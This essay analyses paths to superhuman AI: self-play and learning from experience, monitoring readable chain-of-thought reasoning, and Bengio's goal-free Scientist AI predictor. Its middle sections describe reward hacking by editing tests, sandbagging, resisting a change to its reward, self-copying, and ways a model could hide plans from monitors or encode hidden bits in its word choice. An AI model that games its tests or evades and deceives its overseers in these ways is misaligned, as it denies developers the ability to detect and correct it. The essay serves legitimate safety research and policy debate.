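On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network is weaker than AlphaGo Fan. Search raises its rating by more than 2,000 points, so much of the program's superhuman ability comes from computation during the game.

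The 100–0 result is weaker evidence about the effect of human data than it seems, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. When Silver and colleagues trained old and new network designs on the same games, two of the changes added about 600 Elo points each. AlphaGo Master is also evidence against the view that learning from human examples limits a program to human performance, since it started from human games and still went far beyond the best human players. Reinforcement learning took both AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero past human level. The match between them can't show how much starting from human games held AlphaGo Master back, because it also used hand-designed features that AlphaGo Zero lacked.

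A fairer comparison used the same network design for both players. Silver and colleagues trained one copy on games from KGS, an online Go server. It correctly predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. But with search added to both, the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. The network that better predicted human moves was the weaker player, as Maia is compared with Stockfish in chess. Since the KGS games came from amateurs, though, the result doesn't show how well a network would play after learning only from professionals.

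The self-taught network still chose the professional's move about half the time, without having seen a human game. It discovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored new variations. After three hours of training it focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. Yet it was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn almost at once. After 40 days, the larger network chose the professional's move slightly more often, 51.3% of the time. So in Go, the network became much better than people without steadily becoming less like them, at least in its choice of moves.

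DeepMind's AlphaZero applied the same approach to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. All three games have two features that few tasks outside games share. Their rules are exact, so a program can simulate millions of games without error, and the final result is exactly what the designers care about.

### From games to the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Sutton accept that these programs never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a chapter for an MIT Press book, they argue that this move is now possible. Language models handle a wider range of tasks than game programs did but lost the ability to discover things for themselves, and Silver and Sutton want agents that can do both. These agents would learn continuously over months or years by acting through software, instruments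 and robots and observing the results.

Silver and Sutton think AI systems are close to the limit of what they can learn from human data. They say that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used, or will soon use, most of the sources that could improve a strong system. They call the progress from imitation alone "demonstrably slowing", but give no figures. Human data also can't include a theorem or technology that nobody has discovered. Generating more data by a fixed procedure helps only for a while, because the system outgrows it. Silver and Sutton want the data in every subject to improve along with the system, as the opponent does in self-play.

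Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language, so software can check every step. Like AlphaGo Master, it started from human work, in this case about 100,000 proofs written by mathematicians. It then generated another 100 million through reinforcement learning, by interacting with the proof checker, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checker gave it reliable feedback, because a proof that passes is valid however strange it looks.

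Most tasks have no such judge, so developers often ask people to rate a system's answers. Silver and Sutton object that the rater usually judges an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They call this "prejudgement" and say that it usually sets a limit on performance that the system cannot pass. An expert might give a cake recipe a low mark because of an odd ingredient, although everyone who ate the cake would love it. Such recipes become rarer if the system is trained on the expert's marks and more common if it is trained on the eaters' reports. Silver and Sutton call rewards like the eaters' reports "grounded", and people can still supply them if they report what happened to them.

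This argument shows that a system trained on ratings can't reliably learn what its raters fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton go further and say that such systems "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". That doesn't follow, because raters can reward answers they couldn't have produced. A mathematician who checks and approves a proof of an open conjecture rewards something nobody knew before. These systems are limited by what raters can judge, which in some subjects is far more than what they can do themselves.

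### Rewards that users can correct

Silver and Sutton list dozens of quantities that could serve as rewards, including exam results, energy consumption, profit and likes. Each can be measured, but isn't necessarily the right goal. Winning is the whole aim in Go, whereas a language student's exam results are only a proxy for knowing the language, and a tutor rewarded for them might teach exam technique instead.

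Their answer is a reward that changes, with learning at two levels. At the lower level, the agent learns to maximise a reward calculated from measured signals. At the upper level, the user says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts how the reward combines the signals. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could do the combining. In the simplest version it would be a weighted sum:

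R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

The s terms are measurements, such as steps walked and hours slept, and the w terms are their weights. The agent looks for the behaviour that maximises R. The upper level adjusts the weights to find those that lead to behaviour the user is happy with.

A user might ask a health assistant to improve their fitness, with a reward that at first counts only steps. The assistant learns that late-evening reminders work best, and the user's average rises from 6,000 steps a day to 14,000 while their sleep falls from seven and a half hours to six. When the user complains of exhaustion, the upper level gives sleep a positive weight, and the assistant learns to send its reminders at lunchtime. The user only has to comment occasionally because the assistant can learn from measurements that arrive all day, so a small amount of human feedback can direct much more learning.

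However, the user's judgement still limits the assistant at the upper level. It no longer restricts which reminders the assistant can discover, but it determines which reward the assistant pursues, and the user can correct only what they notice. If the damage takes ten years to appear, or if the assistant finds that flattery raises satisfaction more easily than fitness does, the upper level will adjust the weights in the wrong direction. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes the general objection in the title of his reply, *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

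### Thinking without human language

Silver and Sutton also expect advanced systems to stop reasoning in human language. They accept that a language model that writes text for itself to read can in principle carry out any computation, but they find it "highly unlikely" that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. They expect systems to learn better ones from experience, which might use symbols, or continuous quantities that no sentence can express.

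Silver and Sutton add that a system trained on human thought inherits human mistakes. An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in objects, and one trained 1,000 years ago by the will of God. An agent trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago quantum mechanics. People got beyond each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and changing their minds. They say an agent that doesn't test its ideas against the world in this way becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

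The example supports learning from experiments but not giving up human language, because the people who moved from belief in spirits to quantum mechanics wrote to one another in human languages throughout. Where words were too clumsy, they invented mathematical notation that others could learn. Their conclusions changed enormously, but anyone who studied their reasoning could still follow it.

The argument about raters doesn't support it either. What raters can reward limits how well a system performs, but rewarding measured results can remove that limit while the system still reasons in words, because the reward depends on the result and not on how the system reasons. Silver and Sutton's own examples show this. They quote the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a language model, on the power of rewarding it for results without teaching it how to solve problems, and DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning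 as text. They say that AlphaProof proves theorems quite differently from human mathematicians, but it does so in a formal language that people designed.

Silver and Sutton's remaining claim is that human language is not the most efficient medium for AI reasoning. Their chapter offers no measurements to support this, but the claim may well be right, since AlphaGo Zero plays superb Go without using words. Still, language can be less than ideal and good enough. Anyone deciding whether to keep AI reasoning readable would need to know how much performance that would sacrifice, and Silver and Sutton give no estimate.

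### The safety claims

Silver and Sutton say that learning from experience will increase some risks. An agent that pursues goals on its own over long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, so it requires a great deal of trust. Systems that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may also be harder to interpret. They set three possible benefits against these risks.

An agent that keeps learning can adapt when the world changes, for instance when hardware fails or a pandemic disrupts society. Silver and Sutton think it could also notice that its behaviour was worrying or upsetting people, and stop. A fixed system can't learn from such reactions after its release. But an agent that learns to avoid human disapproval might either behave better or hide what it does, and the same training signal could reward both. The ability to work around a broken component might also help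 it work around a restriction that people had imposed.

They also argue that people can correct a bad reward through the two-level scheme. In the standard cautionary tale, a machine that maximises the number of paperclips uses up the Earth to make them. Silver and Sutton say that under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward well before that point, though they admit that this does not guarantee perfect alignment. The scheme seems a reasonable way to deal with harm that is gradual, visible and reversible. But it depends on the agent accepting the change, and a capable agent that cared about paperclips would have a reason to resist, because it would expect a new reward to mean fewer paperclips.

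The last benefit is that the slowness of real experiments may naturally limit how fast AI systems improve themselves. A new drug, for example, needs trials that nobody can finish overnight. But AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days, and AlphaProof's experience also consisted of computation. Much AI research is computation too, so the limit would be weakest there, where Silver and Sutton hope it will help, although large training runs still take time and hardware.

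### Silver's company

Silver has left DeepMind to put these ideas into practice at Ineffable Intelligence, a company in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round for a European start-up. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. By September it had taken on six people with the title of cofounder, four of whom had worked with Silver at DeepMind.

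Ineffable Intelligence's stated aim is an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In an interview quoted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that gave AI a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. In a talk covered by Physics World, he also illustrated how a system might learn with a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down again. The company appears to have published no results by late 2026. Investors have backed Silver's record and his argument, but their investment isn't evidence that the method works outside games and mathematics.

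Sutton has also started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning. The founders call training on synthetic data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that an agent's knowledge will always need updating because the world is so much more complicated than any agent or simulator.

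Language models have also reportedly made discoveries. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* (2026) that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, and in *AI #196* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. If these results hold up, they would be compatible with the claim in Silver and Sutton's chapter that imitation is not enough "in isolation", because developers also train such models on reward. They would count against Silver's stronger view that language models are fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

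## The case for superhuman ability with reasoning that people can read

A language model trained on reward can surpass its human examples and still reason in English. Some researchers want to preserve that combination as systems pass the human level. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for doing so. Its 41 authors, who wrote as individuals, include employees of the competing companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.

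They want developers to read the chain of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. In practice, a monitor would do most of the reading. This is a program, usually another language model, that flags suspicious reasoning so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or examine it more closely. Spotting signs of misbehaviour is easier than checking the answer, because a reader who can't follow a superhuman proof or a difficult piece of code may still recognise a plan to tamper with the tests.

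This approach needs reward to build ability and imitation to keep the reasoning readable. Imitation helps because pretraining on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do. AlphaZero had no such training. Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that a system like that offers no written reasoning to monitor.

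Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They don't ask developers to keep reasoning readable regardless of the drawbacks. They think monitoring can work because models have to write out their working on hard tasks and tend to do so on many others, even when they don't need to.

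### Why long reasoning passes through the text

Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, a type of neural network built as a stack of layers. To choose a token, the model passes numbers up the stack, and each layer works on what the layers below it produced for the current token and all earlier ones. Nothing passes from a higher layer back to a lower one, so a model with 100 layers performs roughly 100 sequential steps for each token. A longer prompt gives every layer more material to process in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

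A result from a later layer can get back to the first layer only through the tokens the model writes. At about 100 steps in sequence per token, writing ten tokens allows up to about 1,000 steps. But a chain of more than 100 steps has to pass through written text at least once, and a chain of 250 at least twice. Each token also carries little information. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it carries less than 18 bits, while each layer passes thousands of numbers to the next.

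The limit applies to steps that must happen one after another, not to the total amount of work. Adding up 250 numbers takes 249 additions, but a machine that can do many at once needs only eight rounds, because each round adds the numbers in pairs and so halves the count. By contrast, some login systems scramble a password by applying a formula thousands of times, each time to the previous result, and nobody knows a way to skip any of the steps. Even if a 100-layer model could do one round of scrambling per layer, which is a generous assumption, it would have to write down intermediate results to complete 250 rounds.

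It is less clear how much of the planning behind a serious attack has to happen in sequence. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long reasoning because the model would have to plan ahead and avoid detection, but they call this an open question.

The second ground is weaker. Models often state what they are doing even when they may not need to, and researchers have found phrases such as "Let's hack" in the reasoning of models that then exploited a flaw in their reward. Nobody knows how often models do this out of necessity rather than habit. The difference matters because further training can easily change a habit. A model might stop writing such things down after learning that someone reads them, or because developers reward shorter reasoning.

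### What the necessity of text leaves open

Even where a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to understand it. The argument about layers shows only that information passes through the tokens, and the tokens could carry it in a code. Suppose a model used "so" for one value and "therefore" for another. A text with 1,000 such choices could carry 1,000 bits of hidden information and still read like ordinary English. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words in their normal sense by default because of pretraining, but the Transformer architecture doesn't guarantee this, and it could change if developers trained models differently.

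The readable text may also omit the reasoning that leads to harm. A model might write out a long, innocent calculation while choosing a harmful aim within its layers, if choosing the aim takes only a few steps. Some harmful acts also need hardly any reasoning. For example, an agent that controls a company's bank account could empty it with one short command. Korbak and colleagues expect the readable text to miss more such cases as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks and as models become able to do more within their layers.

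A different design could let models reason without text. Researchers have built models that feed their internal numbers back into the network without turning them into words, which allows long chains of latent reasoning. Silver and Sutton expect advanced systems to reason this way. Supporters of readable reasoning would want developers to treat the choice of such a design as a safety decision, and Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers who adopt one should document the decision when they release the model.

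### Whether to grade the reasoning

Supporters of readable reasoning disagree about whether developers should use process supervision or reward only results and leave the chain of thought alone.

Process supervision is the older idea for making models reason well. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), by Hunter Lightman and colleagues, appeared before developers began using outcome reward to train models to reason at length. Three of its authors later supported the paper by Korbak and colleagues: Bowen Baker as a senior author, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever as endorsers. So the two sides of the disagreement include some of the same researchers.

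The best argument for grading the steps is that outcome reward reinforces whatever produces the right result. It would give full marks to the solution of 48 × 25 in which two mistakes cancel. It is also of little use where nobody can check the result, as with advice on a policy whose effects will take 20 years to appear. In such cases, people may be able to judge only the steps. Process supervision could also teach a model to reason in safer ways, whereas a monitor can only catch unsafe reasoning after the model has learned it. Korbak and colleagues find it plausible, "though far from clear", that this would greatly improve behaviour. If it did, they think developers might be justified in accepting a small loss of monitorability.

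The opposing argument is that a model can satisfy a grader by changing what it writes without changing what it does. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass its tests. Honest work succeeds half the time, while secretly editing the tests always succeeds. The table shows the average reward for each approach, first with outcome reward alone and then with an added penalty of 1 for writing down a plan to cheat.

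| What the model does | Outcome reward alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Writes that it will edit the tests, then does | 1 | 0 |
| Edits the tests without writing about it | 1 | 1 |

Rewarding outcomes alone favours cheating, but it doesn't favour hiding the plan to cheat, so a monitor that reads the reasoning has a chance to catch the cheating and the developers can repair the tests. If training also penalises the plans that the monitor finds, the most rewarding approach is to cheat without writing the plan down. The monitor would then find fewer plans, and the developers might take this as a sign of success.

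The example assumes that the model can cheat just as well without writing about it. If it needed the written plan, and silent cheating worked only 30% of the time, honest work would earn more reward and the penalty would work as the developers intended. So penalising bad plans is most dangerous on easier tasks, where models write plans out of habit. On hard tasks, the main danger is that the model will disguise its plan, because a coded plan helps it as much as a plain one and avoids the penalty.

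The strength of the pressure presumably also depends on what the grader looks for. A model has a lot to gain from hiding a motive if the grader marks motives, but little if the grader marks only the steps of a calculation. Developers could perhaps grade only the calculations, but the same network writes both kinds of reasoning, so what it learns from one could affect the other.

At present the case for leaving the reasoning ungraded seems stronger. Developers can add process supervision later if it proves very helpful, but they may not notice if it teaches a model to hide bad plans, because the model's chain of thought would look much like that of a model with no such plans.

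Leaving the chain of thought ungraded is difficult, though. Training a model to give agreeable final answers may also make its reasoning more agreeable, because the same parameters produce both. Raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. If developers publish the chain of thought so that users can report problems, they will probably come under pressure to make it look respectable, which is why Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on publishing it. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that OpenAI accidentally let automated graders see the chain of thought in some training of recent models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found no clear damage to monitorability.

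### Making further training depend on checks

Developers could test during training whether a model's reasoning is becoming less readable, and stop if it is. Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor might go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training. Suppose a developer saves a copy every week, and a monitor catches 95% of planted misbehaviour in week six but only 70% in week eight. Going back to week six would lose two weeks of progress. Repeating the same training would probably cause the same decline, so the developer would also have to change something, such as the reward or the length of the run.

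This rule needs a threshold, and nobody has established how much monitorability is enough. The rule also works only if the test is sound. A developer who saved many copies of a model and always kept the one with the best score might end up choosing a copy that scored well because it was better at hiding things. Choosing copies this way creates some pressure towards hiding, though far less than rewarding the score directly.

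Schulz proposes a more demanding standard based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Developers have mostly relied on the simplest kind, which argues that the model isn't capable of causing one. That argument fails once models become capable enough, so Schulz replaces it with a claim in two parts:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't do anything catastrophic.
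2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to do something catastrophic, a monitor will detect it.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require the chain of thought to be a full or accurate account of the model's reasoning. The model may include irrelevant remarks or do some of its thinking silently, as long as it can't cause a catastrophe through silent thinking alone and the monitor catches any dangerous reasoning it writes out.

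To test the first part, developers would give the model dangerous tasks and prevent it from writing out any reasoning. If the model can still write a long reply, it may reason there, and the test will overstate what it can do without written reasoning. The test may also understate this ability, either because the model underperforms on purpose or because it can't write meaningless filler before answering. Some models do better with filler because the extra tokens let them do more calculations in parallel, so a fair test has to allow for this.

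For the second part, developers would help the model to evade the monitor and see whether it could. They might explain how the monitoring works, suggest ways of hiding the reasoning, give the model private space to plan a code, and use software to search for better tricks. Schulz argues that if any prompt enables a model to evade the monitor, developers should assume that the model can do so after release, when it may well come across descriptions of these tricks, including the research papers about them. In the final test, developers would use reinforcement learning to train the model to get past the monitor. Researchers have found that with enough of this training, a model can evade the monitor completely. Developers would then have to show that ordinary training had put much less pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. Schulz says that nobody yet knows how to make that comparison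 rigorously.

If only another AI can follow a superhuman system's reasoning, people need a separate argument for trusting that AI's report. The first part of the safety case also gets harder to establish as models become able to do more without writing out their reasoning. Schulz's argument is therefore most useful for systems that are dangerous only when they reason at length, and developers may move past such systems quickly.

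In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not the use of the finished model. In the dispute over process supervision, OpenAI sided with leaving the chain of thought ungraded, and its guidelines recommend hiding it from automated graders.

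The guidelines also describe who could stop a training run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a colleague looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. These are real checks, but the people with vetoes work for the company that wants the model. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November OpenAI was testing monitorability during training as well as before release, and requiring a safety review before a model could move to the next stage.

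### The objection from competition

A developer who stops whenever a model becomes hard to check may fall behind one who carries on. If unreadable reasoning turns out to work better, the most capable systems will come from the least cautious companies, and the careful developer will have given up its lead without making anyone safer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, complain of this problem in *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026. They say that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

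One reply is that readable reasoning is useful to the companies themselves. It helps them find faulty tests and work out why an agent failed, and customers don't want an agent that deceives them. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was not always honest about what it had done. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman described this as a decision in the normal course of business. Commercial interest will therefore support some of what safety requires. It offers less protection if unreadable reasoning greatly improves ability and its dangers appear only rarely.

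The extra computation and delays may also be bearable. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which examines both the model's internal activity and its available reasoning, adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. In August the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Another pause, in September, lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Both pauses followed incidents in which agents got past security restrictions. OpenAI could resume after improving its safeguards, but a developer whose best model reasoned in a way nobody could read might have to wait much longer.

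The main reply is that developers should agree on common rules, so that caution doesn't put anyone at a disadvantage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. He explained, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that companies and countries urgently need tools to coordinate as confidence in safety increasingly sets the pace of development. Altman and Brockman propose a series of capability thresholds, and developers would have to show evidence of adequate safeguards to pass each one. They want the first threshold to depend on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

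Pachocki had suggested how to set such a threshold a week earlier, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree not to exceed a set level of ability until monitoring reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They would measure ability partly by log-perplexity, the average pretraining loss per token. On OpenAI's internal code, it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing important mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the average uncertainty about each token fell from the equivalent of 2.7 equally likely options to 2.1. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

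Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it misses what the model gains from reasoning at length, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although developers introduced reasoning models in between. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore let developers keep adding training that rewards outcomes, which is the kind most likely to make the reasoning drift away from readable English. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements, which would have to capture the gains from reasoning at length.

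Companies have taken some steps towards common rules. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for legislation requiring risk assessments and independent testing, and that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki didn't propose an initial limit or a date. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the limits, and that outsiders can't verify its scores.

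A rule about readable reasoning would be even harder to verify. An inspector can test a finished model with a monitor, but if the monitor finds nothing, the inspector also needs to know whether the developer graded the chain of thought during training. Checking that requires access to the training records and the grading software. Even an honest company's assurance wouldn't be enough, since OpenAI and Anthropic both graded chains of thought accidentally.

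## The case for a superhuman predictor without goals of its own

Yoshua Bengio, one of the computer scientists behind modern neural networks, wants to build an AI system that has no intentions. Developers would not need to watch its reasoning for bad intentions, because it would have none. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, called Scientist AI. Scientist AI would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, perhaps far better than any person could and by methods no person would use.

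Proponents of Scientist AI argue that an AI system could escape human control only if it combined intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be brilliant but has almost no way of acting on the world. A chess program has a goal because it favours winning over losing. A program that learns to sort pictures into categories has no goal, but its developers would give it a crude preference if they counted one category twice as heavily as another. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would only give probabilities and explanations.

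### Why Bengio rejects both kinds of training

"Most AI today is trained to act like us, to imitate, to please," Bengio says in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit institute he founded to build Scientist AI. He objects to imitation because people have their own aims and sometimes lie to achieve them. A model that learns from people's writing can take on any of their characters, including dishonest ones. Imitation also wouldn't keep the model at human level, since developers can give it software tools and run millions of copies that exchange information faster than people can.

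Michael Cohen co-wrote the 2025 paper, although he and Hutter defended imitation. Their defence concerned only human extinction, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

Imitation also teaches a system to repeat common claims, such as "AI will never surpass humans", whether or not they are true.

Bengio and colleagues object that a capable system trained with reward may learn to care about the reward and not the task. They compare it to a bear cub that does tricks for fish but can take the fish once it is fully grown. An AI system's reward is a number in a computer's memory, so a system that wanted as much reward as possible would do best to seize control of that memory and stop anyone from switching the system off. This argument applies to an ideal reward-maximiser, and a trained system may be far from that ideal.

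### How the predictor would work

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Together with the 2025 paper, it gives four steps.

1. Software labels the training data. Each record becomes either a fact that someone measured, computed or proved, or a statement that a named source made. A Flat Earth Society page claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the society claimed this in 2025. The record is true even though the claim is false.
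2. A world model proposes theories of cause and effect that would explain the records, and gives each theory a weight. One possible cause of "someone wrote X" is that X is true. Another is that the writer wanted people to believe it.
3. An inference machine, which is a neural network, answers questions by estimating the average of what the theories predict, with each theory counting according to its weight.
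4. For a hard question, the system first proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof, and estimates the probability of each. This improves the answer and gives people something to inspect.

The weights follow Bayes' rule, with a preference for short theories:

weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

If two theories fit the data equally well, the one that takes ten more bits to write down gets 1,024 times less weight. Bengio and colleagues expect this to penalise any theory that contains a hidden agenda, because the agenda adds bits without explaining any more of the data.

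The world model is the part that could take the system past human ability. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo Zero trained one on games it generated from those rules. Similarly, a world model that found compact theories of chemistry could generate unlimited questions to train the inference machine. People could read the theories but might not be able to follow the inference machine's quick judgements. Bengio and colleagues compare these to the intuitions of a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges by eye where it will go.

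The method depends on the world model generating the right theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter, which shows the height of the spot where you are standing. Their system would consider every theory that human scientists have proposed, but it could still miss a better one.

### The predictor as a guard

Scientist AI could also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms of installing it, and surrounding software then decides whether to allow the installation.

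Suppose the patch is for a hospital's booking system and two theories fit what the predictor knows. Under theory A, the patch affects only bookings, and the chance of serious harm is 1%. Under theory B, the patch also changes code that the pharmacy system uses, and the chance is 60%. Theory A has a weight of 0.9 and theory B has 0.1, so the weighted average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

| How the guard estimates harm | Estimate | If the limit is 5% | If the limit is 10% |
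|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the most probable theory | 1% | Allows the patch | Allows the patch |
| Averages the theories | 6.9% | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Uses the worst plausible theory | 60% | Blocks it | Blocks it |

Ordinary training can leave a network relying on a single explanation, as in the first row. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues describe versions of the other two rules. Averaging makes sense if the weights are reliable. The cautious rule in the last row gives some protection if they aren't, but someone has to decide which theories are plausible. For almost any action, some far-fetched theory predicts disaster, so a guard that considered every theory would allow almost nothing.

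The cautious rule's estimate can change abruptly if the rule excludes theories whose weight is below a cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 1%, and engineers install the patch on separate test copies of the hospital's systems. After one test without harm, theory B's weight falls from 10% to 4.3% and the average estimate from 6.9% to 3.5%. After three, theory B's weight is 0.7%, so it is excluded and the cautious estimate falls from 60% to 1%. Scientist AI would choose scientific experiments on the same principle, looking for those whose results would best tell the competing theories apart.

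*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) discusses a guard that compares the top of a probability range with its limit. The guard can then allow the action, refuse it or defer the decision. If the range is 1% to 60%, deferring to the hospital's engineers seems sensible.

Blocking an action can also do harm. Blocking a patch, for example, may leave a system open to attack. The 2026 design therefore compares the odds of harm from acting with the odds from doing nothing. Installing the patch multiplies the odds of harm by about 1.4 if leaving the system unpatched carries a 5% risk, and by more than seven if it carries a 1% risk.

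No rule helps if the world model never thinks of theory B. All three would then give 1%.

### Keeping goals out of training

Bengio and colleagues call the central safety requirement consequence invariance. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and nothing that happens because of its answers may affect its training or which version the developers keep. A weather forecaster has a reason to exaggerate storms if their pay depends on how many people stay safe, but not if they only have to explain past weather. Even rewarding a system after release for accurate forecasts would be risky, because it could improve its accuracy by making the world more predictable.

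Developers could add the later events to the data for a new predictor, but only as ordinary records. A company would find this rule hard to keep. If it replaced a predictor because customers disliked its answers, it would be selecting for answers that customers like.

Training without such a reward could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues limit the probability of this with a formula:

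probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If randomly generated predictors were sorted into groups by their score on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

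The formula follows almost directly from the definitions, so the safety case depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are but offer no measurements. They say that C should be small because training gives no reward for causing harm. They expect R to be tiny because a major catastrophe would require the guard to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a plot needed 20 approvals and the guard had an independent 1% chance of wrongly granting each one, the chance of it granting all 20 would be 1 in 10^40. But mistakes often have a common cause. A guard that wrongly rated an agent as harmless might approve all 20 of its requests.

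The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or hazards that the data give no reason to expect. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might learn things it can't put into words, so getting it to report everything it has learned remains a partly unsolved problem.

### Asking a predictor for plans

Suppose a criminal asks the predictor which email would be most likely to persuade a bank's staff to transfer money, sends it, enters the reply and asks for the next email. The predictor only estimates probabilities, but together with the criminal it works like an agent trying to rob the bank. A simple program could do the criminal's part. Using the predictor this way could be more dangerous than using a model that imitates people, because its plans might be better than any a person could make.

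Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use Scientist AI this way. They suggest that a second copy check each question and answer and withhold any answer too likely to cause harm. They also want laws and security measures. Their 2026 safety argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or agents that developers build around the predictor.

Researchers may succeed in separating prediction from goals inside the predictor, but that won't keep goals out of the systems people build with it. Knowing where those goals came from would still be useful. Developers who wanted an agent would have to write its goal in ordinary code, where others could find it more easily than in a neural network.

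### Predictions that change what they predict

If a trusted system publishes a forecast that a bank has a 5% chance of collapse, customers may leave their money there and the bank may well survive. If the forecast is 90%, they may rush to withdraw it and bring the bank down. Either forecast could be accurate once published, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the system should give, and a system with a hidden preference could choose the one it preferred.

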